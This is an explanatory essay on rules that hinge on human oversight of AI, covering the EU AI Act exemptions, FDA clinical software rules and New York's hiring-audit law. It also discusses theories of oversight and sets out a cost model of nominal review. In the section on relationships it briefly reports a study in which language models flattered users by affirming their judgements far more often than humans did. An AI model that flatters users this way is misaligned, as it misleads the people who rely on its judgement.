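The AI Act has a similar threshold for publishers. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) has required deployers to label text that AI has generated or manipulated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to label the text if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. This exemption gives publishers a reason to pay for an editor if they expect a label to put readers off.

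The European Commission (2026) explains both conditions in guidelines of 20 July. Suppose the hotel chain is a listed company that puts an AI-written sustainability report on its website. It must label the report unless people in relevant roles, such as compliance staff, have reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Ordinary descriptions of its rooms need no label, even without review, as long as they make no claims about matters such as health or sustainability.

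Human review here means that people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examine the substance of the text. At a minimum, they must check the facts. Editorial control means that an editor has the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses it. Spell-checking, automated review, a written editorial policy and cursory approval do not qualify. In an example from the European Commission, articles still need a label when a second AI system edits them and a human then corrects the grammar.

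The exception also depends on when the human approves the text. If a journalist approves an article and the newspaper then has AI rewrite the opening, the exception no longer applies. Without this rule, a publisher could have an editor approve a careful draft, then have AI replace it and still use the exception.

These guidelines describe work that someone must do, whereas Article 14 lists things that overseers must be able to do. The guidelines also serve the accountability aim, because the editorially responsible party must hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and that party's identity and contact details should be easy to find. A reader of an unlabelled article can therefore find out who is legally responsible for it, but not whether anyone checked the facts.

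A company that breaks the labelling rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. A large publisher that relies on nominal review therefore risks far more than an editor's salary, but only if an authority finds out how the review took place.

### Medical software that a clinician can check

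US device law uses a different test, which depends on whether a professional could check the software's advice. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. Manufacturers can sell this software without clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can save them much time and money.

The software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, so the radiology software mentioned earlier does not qualify, however carefully a radiologist checks it. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines. It must support or advise health professionals, not patients. Finally, it must let the professionals independently review the basis of each recommendation, and the manufacturer must not intend them to rely primarily on the software when they diagnose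 or treat someone.

The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), describes what this last criterion requires. Manufacturers should explain the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, the logic of its algorithm, the data behind it and its validation results. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unusual data. For example, a program that recommends a blood thinner might display the guideline it followed, the patient's kidney function and a warning that the latest blood test is six months old. A program that warns of an emergency may fail the criterion because the doctor has no time to review its reasoning.

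The FDA's 2022 guidance generally treated a single, specific recommendation as a reason to regulate the software. Under the January 2026 revision, the agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as it meets the other criteria.

This threshold gives manufacturers a reason to make their software easier to check. But the exemption depends on the product's design and intended use, so it still applies even if busy doctors accept every recommendation without reading it. The manufacturer benefits because doctors are able to review the recommendations, but the hospital has to pay for the time reviewing takes.

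### The high-risk class and its exceptions

Under the AI Act, the largest regulatory benefit comes from keeping a system out of the high-risk class. Article 6 places a system in that class if its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment. Article 6(3) lets providers exempt a listed system if it meets at least one of four conditions. The high-risk duties of providers and deployers, including the duty to arrange human oversight, do not apply to an exempt system.

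Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a person's involvement has "no effect" on whether a system's purpose is on the list of high-risk uses. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, is recruitment software whether or not a recruiter is involved. However, the type and degree of human involvement may help a provider show that a system performs only the kind of minor task that Article 6(3) exempts. A provider cannot earn the exemption for a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

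The law firm Arthur Cox says that human involvement has no effect on classification and does not mention its possible role under Article 6(3). Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) explains that role in the body, but its closing advice is that human oversight "does not impact the classification". A provider who read only Arthur Cox's summary or Freshfields' closing advice would miss a possible, though narrow, exemption.

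The four conditions in Article 6(3) cover systems intended to:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for;
- improve the result of a completed human activity, for instance by flagging contradictions in a finished report;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless there is "proper human review";
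- prepare for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions that an official will need.

Only the condition on detecting patterns mentions human review. The draft gives the example of a public authority whose software looks for inconsistencies in eligibility checks that officials have already completed. A proper review requires someone to consider the software's findings together with the evidence behind the original assessment. The software must also give information about each discrepancy, not just flag it. Oddly, the draft's general paragraph on human involvement refers to the other three conditions but not this one.

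The bank's CV-ranking software does not qualify for the exceptions. Ranking and scoring involve a value judgement, so they are unlikely to be narrow procedural tasks, and a specific evaluation of an applicant is more than preparation. The exceptions also exclude any system that profiles people, however much the recruiter reviews its output. According to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), recruitment and credit tools usually profile people in some way.

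A provider also cannot avoid the rules by dividing up its product. A program that only turns free-form CVs into structured data might count as performing a narrow procedural task. But if its output feeds a ranking that influences who gets an interview, the European Commission would assess the parser and the ranker as one system. The exceptions can still cover more modest tools, and Freshfields cites the draft's example of software that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's instructions.

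The provider makes the first assessment. It must document its reasons before putting the system on the market and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can demand the assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Buyers can also check the database, and Osborne Clarke expects them not to buy a system if they disagree with its classification. This gives the provider a commercial reason to be careful, at least where the buyer would bear some of the legal risk.

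A deployer could still buy an exempt system and skip the review that justified the exemption, which might count as changing the system's intended purpose. According to the general part of the European Commission draft, a deployer that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk can take on the provider's duties. That threat is serious in principle, but someone would first have to notice that the deployer was skipping the review.

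CDT Europe, a digital rights group, objects that several of the draft's examples wrongly suggest that human oversight can take a system out of the high-risk class, according to CADE Project's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*. The group wants more emphasis on automation bias and no exemption for any system that materially influences decisions, even if it seems to meet one of the conditions. The draft's general rules already come close to this position, since they require a narrow reading of the exemption and treat material influence as a limit on it. But providers who assess their own products may well look for the example that most resembles theirs, so a misleading example could influence them more than a sound general rule.

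The European Commission published the guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. Its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still lists them as a draft awaiting formal adoption. The final version will not bind the courts. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that it is due by the end of 2026.

### New York City's audit law

New York City set a threshold of this kind in Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. The law covers hiring and promotion tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

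Under the city's rules, a tool is covered if the employer relies solely on its score, gives the score more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement. Suppose a recruiter gives 30% of the weight to the software's score, 35% to experience and 35% to a written test. The law does not apply unless the score can overrule the other two. If the score counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, the law applies. An outsider cannot tell from the job advertisement which weights the recruiter uses or whether the recruiter sticks to them.

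For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for the required documents as a job applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 (about 5%) had posted an audit report and 13 (about 3%) a notice for candidates.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may have used no scoring software, or used it only as a minor factor. Some may have posted documents that the students could not find, which would be a different failure of transparency. Others may have ignored the law, or overstated their recruiters' role so that it would not apply. Because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, the absence of a notice cannot establish a violation, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

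The published audits are hard to interpret for the same reason. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8, a threshold commonly used as a rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. The ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so a tool that shortlists 24% of women and 30% of men scores 0.8. The high ratios may mean that the tools are fair. But an employer with a poor result could stop using the tool, or decide that its recruiters have enough discretion that the law doesn't apply, and its audit would never be published.

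In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the city's enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also found that the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools, and that three quarters of their test calls about such tools to the city's helpline did not reach the right office.

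The Comptroller's audit is better evidence of weak enforcement than of evasion. The two reviews covered the same companies, so the gap between one case and 17 is not due to different samples. But the 17 are potential violations, and one company may account for several. Confirming them would require internal records of how recruiters used the scores. The small number of complaints is not very informative either, because applicants seldom know that software has ranked them, and those who did complain might not have reached the department.

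### When such thresholds help

There is a good case for making rules depend on human involvement. Many of the dangers these rules address are greater when nobody exercises judgement, so it would be wasteful to impose the same duties on a newspaper that checks every fact and a website that checks none. Such rules also give organisations a reason to pay for human judgement they might otherwise cut. If Article 50(4) required a label on all AI-written news, a publisher would have to label an article even after an editor had spent an hour checking it, and might decide to skip the check.

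The same incentive encourages organisations to review in name only if the test is weak or nobody applies it. The Commission's guidelines on labelling set a demanding test, while New York's law lets employers decide privately that their recruiters have enough discretion. The rules also differ in how much evidence exempt organisations leave behind.

| Rule | Who first decides that the exemption applies | What outsiders can see |
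|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and UK Articles 22A to 22D | The organisation making the decision | Little, unless someone asks or complains |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | The publisher | Who holds editorial responsibility |
| US exemption for clinical software | The manufacturer | The explanation given to users |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | The provider | An entry in the EU database |
| Local Law 144 | The employer | Usually nothing |

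New York could borrow from Article 6(3) and require employers to register any scoring software they use, even if they believe the law does not cover it, and to state briefly how much weight it carries in their decisions. Investigators could then compare the statement with hiring records. If a bank claimed that its score counted for 30% but had interviewed nobody from the bottom half of the ranking in a year, they would have reason to question the claim.

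## Theories of why a human should oversee AI

A register of scoring software would help investigators find out how much a recruiter's judgement counts, but it would not settle the disagreement among writers on oversight about what that judgement is for. Some see the overseer as a safeguard against harm, some as a person who can serve many purposes, and others as an ordinary part of management. Critics suspect that overseers mainly make flawed systems look acceptable.

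### A safeguard against harm

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the claim that the main objective of oversight is to reduce risk. On their account, overseers are effective if they meet four conditions:

- They have causal power, meaning that they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A recruiter who can correct a ranking only after the interviews are over has no such power.
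- They have epistemic access, meaning that they know enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. The revenue manager needs to know that the airport has closed, and not only that bookings have surged.
- They have self-control, meaning that they can decide on any course open to them and follow through. Exhaustion can undermine it, and so can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.
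- They have fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk while giving other interests suitable weight.

The list can help explain why oversight failed. If a recruiter never corrects the ranking of the applicant in 140th place, the screen may hide the parsing error, people may lose concentration after 200 CVs, or the recruiter may not care. Training might help with the last two problems, but only a better screen would help with the first.

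Sterz and colleagues adopt a definition of moral responsibility under which anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is also morally responsible for what happens. They therefore summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and they leave open how much is enough in a given setting. Lawyers at the 2025 seminar that Langer and colleagues document concluded that legal criteria alone cannot determine how much is enough, because any threshold for "sufficient" oversight involves a value judgement.

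Gaube and colleagues build on these conditions in the framework they developed from the seminar, but they judge oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe. Overseers can achieve this by taking over when a system fails or by catching its errors. The hardest way is to correct only the wrong outputs, so that person and software together do better than either would alone. A revenue manager who cancels every high price will catch the storm-night error but will also lose the income from a real trade fair.

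The two tests can give different results for a manager who cancels the storm-night price only to protect the brand. The stranded families benefit, but Sterz and colleagues would not count this as effective oversight of the risk to guests, because the manager did not intend to protect them. Their test seems better at predicting what the manager will do next time, when an unfair price might attract no publicity.

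### An overseer whose pay depends on sales

Suppose the manager earns a bonus of 2% of room revenue. If the last ten rooms would have sold anyway, cutting their price from €360 to €120 costs the hotel €2,400 and the manager €48. Does the bonus rule out fitting intentions?

A bonus does not by itself make a manager unfit to oversee an AI system. Sterz and colleagues require overseers to intend to reduce risks, but allow them to take other interests into account. A manager can want both the bonus and fair prices, and give up €48 without much regret. The bonus matters more when the sums are larger, when nobody else would notice the harm, or when the manager has to make the same sacrifice every week.

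A harder problem is that an overseer's intentions must fit the role "or some other relevant standard", and the employer usually defines the role. If the hotel hires somebody to maximise revenue, wanting to maximise revenue fits the role, though it wouldn't fit the role of somebody hired to protect guests. We therefore can't use this condition to decide what an overseer should aim at unless something else, such as a law or a moral argument, has already fixed the aim. Article 14(2) of the AI Act will fix the aim for the bank's recruiter once it applies, but the Act doesn't fix one for the hotel's manager.

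Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring. One employee has to reduce unfairness in the software's ranking of applicants but, as HR manager, also has to invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite additional applicants who look less suitable. Paying the employee for each post filled would presumably make the conflict worse, since extra interviews take time and may not fill the post any sooner.

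The AI Act regulates what people do and, as Sterz and colleagues note, has no direct equivalent of fitting intentions. Its penalties give organisations a strong reason to comply, but the bank would pay them, not the recruiter who receives the bonus. An inspector cannot observe the recruiter's intentions but can check the bonus scheme for incentives that could distort them. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly instead of examining them.

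Making overseers more answerable does not reliably improve their decisions. They may take more care if they expect to justify what they decide. But if they must file a report after every override, they may let a bad output stand because they doubt they could explain the change. Some bored overseers in badly designed jobs may also override good outputs just to feel needed.

Another option is to divide the work. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of patterns over days or weeks, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. At the bank, a recruiter could review CVs, a developer could track shortlisting rates, and a compliance officer could suspend the software. At least one of them should have no stake in how fast the bank fills its vacancies. But dividing the work can make it unclear who is responsible, a risk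 Gaube and colleagues found with two formally designated overseers when they applied their framework to a hiring case.

### Nine jobs for the human in the loop

Sterz and colleagues acknowledge reasons to involve a person besides risk reduction, including accuracy, trust, autonomy and accountability, and see no obvious conflict between these and their own account. Legal scholars have been less optimistic about combining these aims.

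Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain in *Humans in the Loop* that policymakers who put a human in the loop rarely explain what they want that person to do. The paper sets out nine possible roles, which can overlap. The examples here apply these roles to the hotel and the bank.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors and bias, and allow for unusual cases | A recruiter spots a misread CV |
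| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down in an emergency | A manager sets prices by hand when the software fails |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make a decision more acceptable | A recruiter explains a rejection |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people affected | A person considers the applicant's case |
| Accountability | Bear liability or blame | A named manager answers for a tripled price |
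| Stand-in | Serve as proof that someone has acted, or represent human values | The bank tells its board that a person checks every shortlist |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Rejections wait a day for a signature |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | The chain retains a manager whom it no longer needs |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | A receptionist explains a price to a guest |

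A person can fill several of these roles without ever correcting an output. If a recruiter approves every shortlist unread, the bank can still tell its board about the recruiter, and can blame them later. Sterz and colleagues would call this recruiter ineffective, but the recruiter would be enough for someone who wanted only a stand-in or a scapegoat. The article is about regulation, and none of its nine roles is specifically to protect the firm's revenue, although a corrective overseer may also do that.

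Safety, responsibility and dignity are common reasons for wanting human control of AI. In *On the Purpose of Meaningful Human Control of AI* (2023), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues that institutions must state why they want human control before they can decide how to organise it.

Langer and colleagues record Anne Lauber-Rönsberg's more general list of objectives, which comes with activities that can serve them, from approving every output to examining one after somebody contests it. The choice of activity affects which applicants benefit. If the bank has a person re-examine every rejection that an applicant contests, it respects the applicants who complain and gives them someone to hold to account. But this does little for applicants who never suspect a mistake. They could gain more if a recruiter checked a random sample of rejections.

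### When one purpose defeats another

Designs for different purposes can also conflict. Suppose the hotel chain requires two signatures for any price change above 50%. The delay gives people time to think, which serves the friction role. But if the software starts offering suites for €9 at midnight, the same rule delays the manager, who needs to raise the prices at once.

Giving reasons can conflict with accuracy. A recruiter who must explain each rejection may rely on grounds that are easy to state, such as a missing certificate, rather than on a sounder overall judgement. Crootof and colleagues also note a lively debate over how far the reasons people give are rationalisations. An applicant may find an explanation respectful even if it had little to do with the decision.

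Correcting errors can conflict with equal treatment. A recruiter with discretion can make allowance for a career break, but fatigue and prejudice can also influence the decision. Software that scores every CV in the same way is more consistent, though its scoring may still be unfair.

Crootof and colleagues trace many such failures to the habit of dividing work between humans and machines according to what each does better. Engineers call this MABA-MABA, after "men are better at" and "machines are better at". It goes back to a 1951 list by the psychologist Paul Fitts, who judged machines better at routine tasks and humans better at improvising. But combining them creates a new system with weaknesses of its own. The human may be too slow for the software's speed to help, or may have no time to think because the software is so fast.

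A step towards more human control can make a system less safe, as a naval accident in 2017 shows. The captain of the destroyer USS John S. McCain distrusted a new navigation system that was prone to errors, and so used it in manual mode. The captain did not know that this mode removed several safeguards and let sailors at different stations transfer the steering without realising it. A notice showed which station had control, but the type was so small that neither helmsman saw it. The ship seemed impossible to steer and collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died.

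For this reason, Crootof and colleagues want policymakers to regulate the combination of person and software rather than just add a person. At the bank, policymakers would examine the recruiter's screen, caseload and authority together with the ranking. They would also decide which purpose takes priority when two conflict, a choice that a general requirement for a human in the loop leaves to the bank.

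### A check on the controller

Salgado-Criado approaches human oversight from operations management, starting with the control loop. The hotel's pricing software is one such loop. It measures bookings, compares them with its goal, changes prices and measures again. The software relies on a model of demand learned from past data, and it works well only while that model roughly matches the market.

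The software controls bookings through prices, and the manager oversees the software by checking whether it does this well and, if it does not, changing its settings or taking decisions away from it. A commercial director in turn oversees the manager, and a board oversees the director. If nobody provides oversight at one level, a higher level, a regulator or the market may end up doing so, often too late.

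On this view, the recruiter who chooses every interviewee is part of the controller, not an overseer. Salgado-Criado argues that a person inside the loop lacks the perspective and independence to judge it, and that holding that person responsible for the whole loop can hide who made the decisions. Someone else should therefore oversee the recruiter and the software together.

Whether a person oversees a system or is part of it depends on where you draw the system's boundary. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of an automated production line that sends its goods to a human inspector, who rejects the faulty ones. You can describe the line as one system and the inspector as its overseer, or treat both as a single system with a human in the loop, without changing anything in the factory. Similarly, the recruiter oversees the ranking software but is a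 component of the bank's hiring process.

Manheim and Homewood call this choice of boundary a management decision, but one that is more than a matter of wording because it can affect how people run the system. If the bank labels the recruiter an overseer, it may conclude that it needs no further check, whereas labelling the recruiter a component gives it a reason to appoint one. So even if the definition is wrong, Salgado-Criado's point about independence still holds: a person responsible for filling the post should not be the only check on how the bank fills it.

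### Does every AI system need oversight?

Salgado-Criado argues that all AI systems need oversight, whatever their legal risk class. The argument can be reconstructed in four premises and a conclusion:

1. Every AI system has flaws, and its performance can decline as conditions change.
2. Failures cause losses, which range from missed revenue to harm to individuals, so risk is a matter of degree.
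3. The system may overlook its own failures, for example when the market no longer matches its model.
4. A well-governed organisation detects and corrects failures that would cause losses, and looks for ways to improve performance.
5. Every AI system therefore needs a check from outside its own control loop.

The premises about flaws, losses and blind spots are plausible. The claim about good governance is weaker because it leaves out the cost of checking. Suppose the hotel chain uses AI to choose photos for its staff newsletter, and bad choices cost it €50 a year in wasted time. Having a manager check the photos for an hour a month, at €40 an hour, would cost €480 a year, so a well-governed company would skip the checks.

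A defender could reply that readers who complain about a bad photo already provide some oversight. The conclusion would then hold, but it would require very little oversight. The argument does show that a low legal risk class doesn't justify leaving a system without oversight, since a pricing error can ruin a hotel's season without endangering anyone's rights.

It is also unclear whose losses the organisation should care about. If only its own losses matter, the argument justifies overseeing the hotel's prices to protect revenue but gives the manager no reason to look for discrimination among guests. Extending the argument to outsiders requires a moral or legal claim that the chain owes them something, which does not follow from control theory.

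### From "needs oversight" to "needs a human"

Even if a system needs oversight, it may not need a human overseer. Salgado-Criado treats the choice of overseer as a separate question and suggests comparing people and machines on speed, reliability, cost and precision. Machines will sometimes be the better choice. Banks can automate the handling of low-priority money-laundering alerts, and fast systems such as high-frequency trading need automatic containment. A program with fixed limits may also be more predictable than a person who is ill, badly trained or under pressure from an unscrupulous boss.

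At the hotel, a rule that blocks any price above twice the monthly average would have stopped the storm-night increase in less than a second. It would also have blocked some sensible prices during the trade fair, so a human has to weigh the protection against the lost income, but perhaps only once a season.

The managers Salgado-Criado interviewed nevertheless assigned oversight to a person in every case, mainly for accountability. This adds the premise that somebody must answer for the system and that only a person can. But it doesn't follow that the person must watch the system work. Salgado-Criado points out that when a lift injures its passengers, the manufacturer or the maintenance company may be liable even though no one was supervising the lift. A hotel director could likewise answer for prices that only software checks. It does help if the accountable person works with the system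 every day, because they can then explain its behaviour better than a distant director could.

Another argument for human oversight is that any software overseeing the pricing software also has flaws and so, by the argument above, needs its own check. Adding more software only moves the problem up a level. In practice, the chain of oversight ends with people because organisations hold people responsible at the top. This supports having a human somewhere in the chain, but not at every link.

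The strength of the case for a human overseer thus depends on the purpose. For technical and business aims, it depends on whether a person or software does the job better or more cheaply, which may change as software improves. For accountability, a person must be answerable but need not do the monitoring. The case is strongest for dignity, because if applicants are entitled to have another human being consider them, no program can provide that, however accurate its rankings. Safety falls in between. Applicants mostly need protection that works, but Article 14 settles the question for high-risk systems by requiring that natural persons can oversee them.

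### False comfort and misplaced blame

Critics object that human overseers often cannot do the job. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examines 41 policy documents and argues that people are unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them, so the policies legitimise flawed algorithms without fixing them. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that organisations often adopt AI because they hope it will outdo human experts, and then appoint those same experts to catch its mistakes.

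A weak overseer can be worse than none if the organisation would not have used the AI without one. Suppose a bank's recruiter catches one in ten of the wrongful rejections made by a biased hiring tool. If the bank would use the tool anyway, the recruiter does some good. But if the bank's compliance team approves the tool only because a recruiter has the final say, applicants face a tool the bank would not otherwise have used, and nine in ten of its wrongful rejections stand.

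Legitimacy also has commercial value. In an Oxford Internet Institute podcast, the legal scholar Johann Laux explained that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, and that trust is a good predictor of whether they will use it. That trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. A company can therefore profit from announcing human oversight that achieves nothing, at least until people discover that it is ineffective.

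Green proposes moving the burden from individuals to institutions, so that a public body must justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that people can oversee it before relying on overseers. Sterz and colleagues accept much of the criticism but argue against giving up on oversight, because the research is mixed and human operators have caught automated errors in some important cases. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* similarly calls oversight a necessary safeguard, but one that may remain "an illusion of control" as the EU currently conceives it.

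The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is more concerned about the overseers. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human closest to an automated system can take the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The title refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Crootof and colleagues describe several accidents that fit. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant took actions that uncovered the reactor core, but their instruments showed an open valve as closed, and they had no gauge for whether water covered the core. Boeing initially blamed the pilots after two 737 Max crashes killed 346 people. Investigators later found a design flaw in the automated flight controls. Boeing had misled the regulator about these controls, so training materials lacked adequate information.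 The US Navy charged the captain of the USS John S. McCain with homicide, then spent nearly half a billion dollars on a modified version of the ship's navigation system.

Operators who are blamed may still be at fault, and the conditions of Sterz and colleagues offer a way to tell. Under these conditions, responsibility depends on causal power, knowledge and self-control. The 737 Max pilots lacked knowledge that Boeing could have given them. A recruiter with 20 seconds for each CV also lacks knowledge, so it would be unfair to blame them for a discriminatory shortlist. It would be fair to blame a recruiter who saw the pattern, had the authority to stop it and chose not to.

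The accountability aim therefore depends on much the same conditions as the safety aim. To hold a recruiter fairly accountable for the shortlist, the bank must provide the time, information and authority that the recruiter would also need to improve it. A bank that only wants someone to blame does not need to provide these. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that many failures in these arrangements lie outside the human's control, and that the law should take this into account when assigning responsibility.

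### Planning for fallible overseers

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Laux answers the critics by expecting overseers to fail and proposing that oversight be designed to allow for this. Overseers may be incompetent or have harmful incentives. Democracies face the same problem with officials and deal with it through measures such as limited terms, collective decisions, transparency and a duty to give reasons. Laux proposes applying similar principles to the people who oversee AI.

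The bank could rotate its overseers every six months so that none grows too comfortable with the software or the hiring managers. A second recruiter could reread 50 rejected CVs from each batch without seeing the first recruiter's decisions. Both recruiters could record their reasons, which applicants could challenge.

This arrangement answers part of Green's objection because it no longer relies on one vigilant person. It may also ease Elish's worry, since a written record makes it harder to blame a design failure on whoever signed last. But two recruiters with the same bonus scheme may miss the same problems, and each may assume the other is checking carefully. Distrust of overseers also leaves open whether the bank should use the software at all.

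In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) draws on sociology and studies of organisations to argue that expertise develops through a professional's dealings with others and is not just an individual attribute. On this view, the quality of oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people their decisions affect.

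Each relationship could supply information that the recruiter's screen does not. A colleague might mention that career breaks are common among good candidates in a certain field. The recruiter might tell the developer that two-column CVs keep ending up at the bottom. A rejected applicant who phones to ask why may reveal a parsing error that nobody at the bank could see. At the hotel, receptionists hear from angry guests long before the monthly revenue figures arrive.

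Banks fears that AI will weaken these ties. Professionals who receive a confident score or a fluent answer may think they need not consult a colleague. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that flattered them. The study covers conversations with chatbots, and it is less clear that a ranked list of CVs has the same effect, though a recruiter who asks a chatbot to confirm a shortlist could well be flattered in this way.

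Good relationships cannot replace authority, because a recruiter with helpful colleagues still cannot protect an applicant without the power to change the ranking. A recruiter who is close to the sales director may also hear more about unfilled posts than about unfair rejections. Building relationships and rereading CVs also take paid time. Rereading 50 CVs per batch at five minutes each takes just over four hours, and most of the benefit may go to applicants the bank would otherwise never hear of again.

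## A worked model of how much checking a firm will pay for

A simple model shows when a firm will pay a person to check an AI system's outputs, and when it will pay too little.

Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, and d the chance that the overseer catches and corrects a wrong output. A check costs c. An uncorrected error costs the firm F and costs people outside it E, the external harm. On average, the firm gains p·d·F − c from a check. Society, meaning the firm and the outsiders together, gains p·d·(F + E) − c.

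The figures below are illustrative, since real catch rates depend on the task and the overseer. In both cases p is 2%, d is 70% and c is €2, which buys three minutes of work at €40 an hour.

### Two firms, one kind of check

Suppose the hotel's software has flagged a large price cut for review. If the cut is a mistake, the hotel loses €400 but no outsider suffers harm, so F is €400 and E is zero. A check gains the hotel 0.02 × 0.7 × €400 − €2, or €3.60. The hotel will check even if no law requires it, and that amount of checking is also best for society. The check pays whenever an error would cost more than about €143, which helps explain why revenue managers look only at exceptions.

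A wrongful rejection costs the bank little, because another good applicant is usually available. Let F, the bank's loss, be €50 and E, the applicant's loss, be €5,000. Each check then loses the bank €1.30, so a bank that considers only its own money won't check, even though society gains €68.70 each time it does.

Now suppose a law requires a person to be present for every rejection but does not specify what that person must do. The recruiter could glance at each CV for nine seconds, at a cost of €0.10, and catch 10% of the errors. Over 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, the options compare as follows.

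| | Hotel, full check | Bank, full check | Bank, glance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | €2,000 | €2,000 | €100 |
| Errors caught | 14 | 14 | 2 |
| Loss avoided by the firm | €5,600 | €700 | €100 |
| Loss avoided by outsiders | €0 | €70,000 | €10,000 |
| Firm's net gain | €3,600 | −€1,300 | €0 |
| Society's net gain | €3,600 | €68,700 | €10,000 |

The bank breaks even on the glance, so it prefers that to the full check. Society then gains €10 per CV instead of €68.70. A rule that only requires a human to be present therefore leads to nominal review, even if everyone at the bank is honest and can do the calculation.

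Article 14 of the AI Act requires more than a human's presence, but *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) points out that a regulator can observe only procedure, such as whether the firm assigned and trained somebody. If inspectors look no further, a reviewer's glance may satisfy them too.

### How much of the harm must the firm bear?

Suppose the bank has to pay a share s of the applicant's loss. Its gain from a full check becomes 70s − 1.30 euros, and its gain from a glance becomes 10s. The bank starts to gain from a full check at a share of about 1.9%, but it gains more from a glance until s exceeds about 2.2%, or €108 per wrongful rejection. At that point, an uncorrected error costs the bank about €158, including its own €50 loss.

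The share is small because the applicant's loss is large compared with the cost of a check, and it is enough only for this particular check. If a second recruiter raised the cost to €10 and the catch rate to 95%, society would gain €85.95 per CV, but the bank would have to bear 31% of the harm before it preferred this option. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) reaches the general result that firms able to choose any level of checking choose too little whenever they bear less than the full social cost of errors, and that they spend more on checking as their liability rises.

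Liability also has to make the firm pay for enough of the harm to change how it checks. If one in 100 wrongly rejected applicants finds out and wins full compensation, the bank bears only 1% of the harm on average and still checks only at a glance. For the bank to check more carefully, courts would have to award each applicant who wins a claim about €10,800, more than twice the actual loss.

Who is liable also matters. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, by De Chiara, Manna and Singh, compares liability for AI developers with liability for the operators who use their systems. It finds that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor. A 1% share would not meet that condition at the bank, because it would cost the bank money without changing the review.

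Operators may also misjudge the software's error rate. If the bank believes the rate is 0.5% when it is really 2%, it will choose the full check only once it bears about 12% of the harm. *Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2022) shows that strict liability, which applies regardless of fault, is not the best rule when an operator overestimates an algorithm's accuracy. The manufacturer can exploit this mistake by investing too little in quality.

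### What the arithmetic leaves out

The model assumes that overseers never reject a correct output. If the revenue manager wrongly cancels 1% of the correct prices, and each mistake loses the hotel €400, the average loss is €3.92 per check, more than the €3.60 the hotel gained.

The model also leaves out reputation, which would raise F. If each wrongful rejection had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a scandal that cost the bank €1 million, the bank's expected loss from each one would rise by €100, just short of the €108 needed for a full check.

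Regulators' penalties could work more directly. A full check costs the bank €1.30 more than a glance, so a fine for glancing only has to average just over €1.30 per review. If inspectors examined one review in 1,000 and could tell a glance from a full check, a fine of just over €1,300 would be enough.

Overseers tire, so d is not constant. The hotel's check still breaks even at a catch rate of 25%, but a manager who has been reviewing prices for hours may catch fewer errors than that.

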